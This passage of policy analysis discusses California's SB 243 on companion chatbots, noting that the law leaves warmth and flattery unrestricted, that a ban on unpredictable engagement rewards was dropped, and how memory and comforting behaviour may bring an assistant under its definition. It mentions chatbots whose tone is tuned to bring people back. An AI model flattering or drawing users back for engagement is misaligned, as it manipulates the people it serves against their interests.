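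SB 243 doesn't restrict warmth or flattery, so a company can comply with the law and still tune its chatbot's tone to bring people back. An early version would have barred operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

It is debatable whether an ordinary warm assistant counts as a companion chatbot. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company can't avoid it just by advertising the system as a productivity tool. An assistant that remembers people's troubles, comforts them and continues the conversation the next day could well meet the definition, while one with no memory and a plain manner probably wouldn't. A company that didn't want the law to apply to its assistant would therefore have a reason to make it less like a friend.
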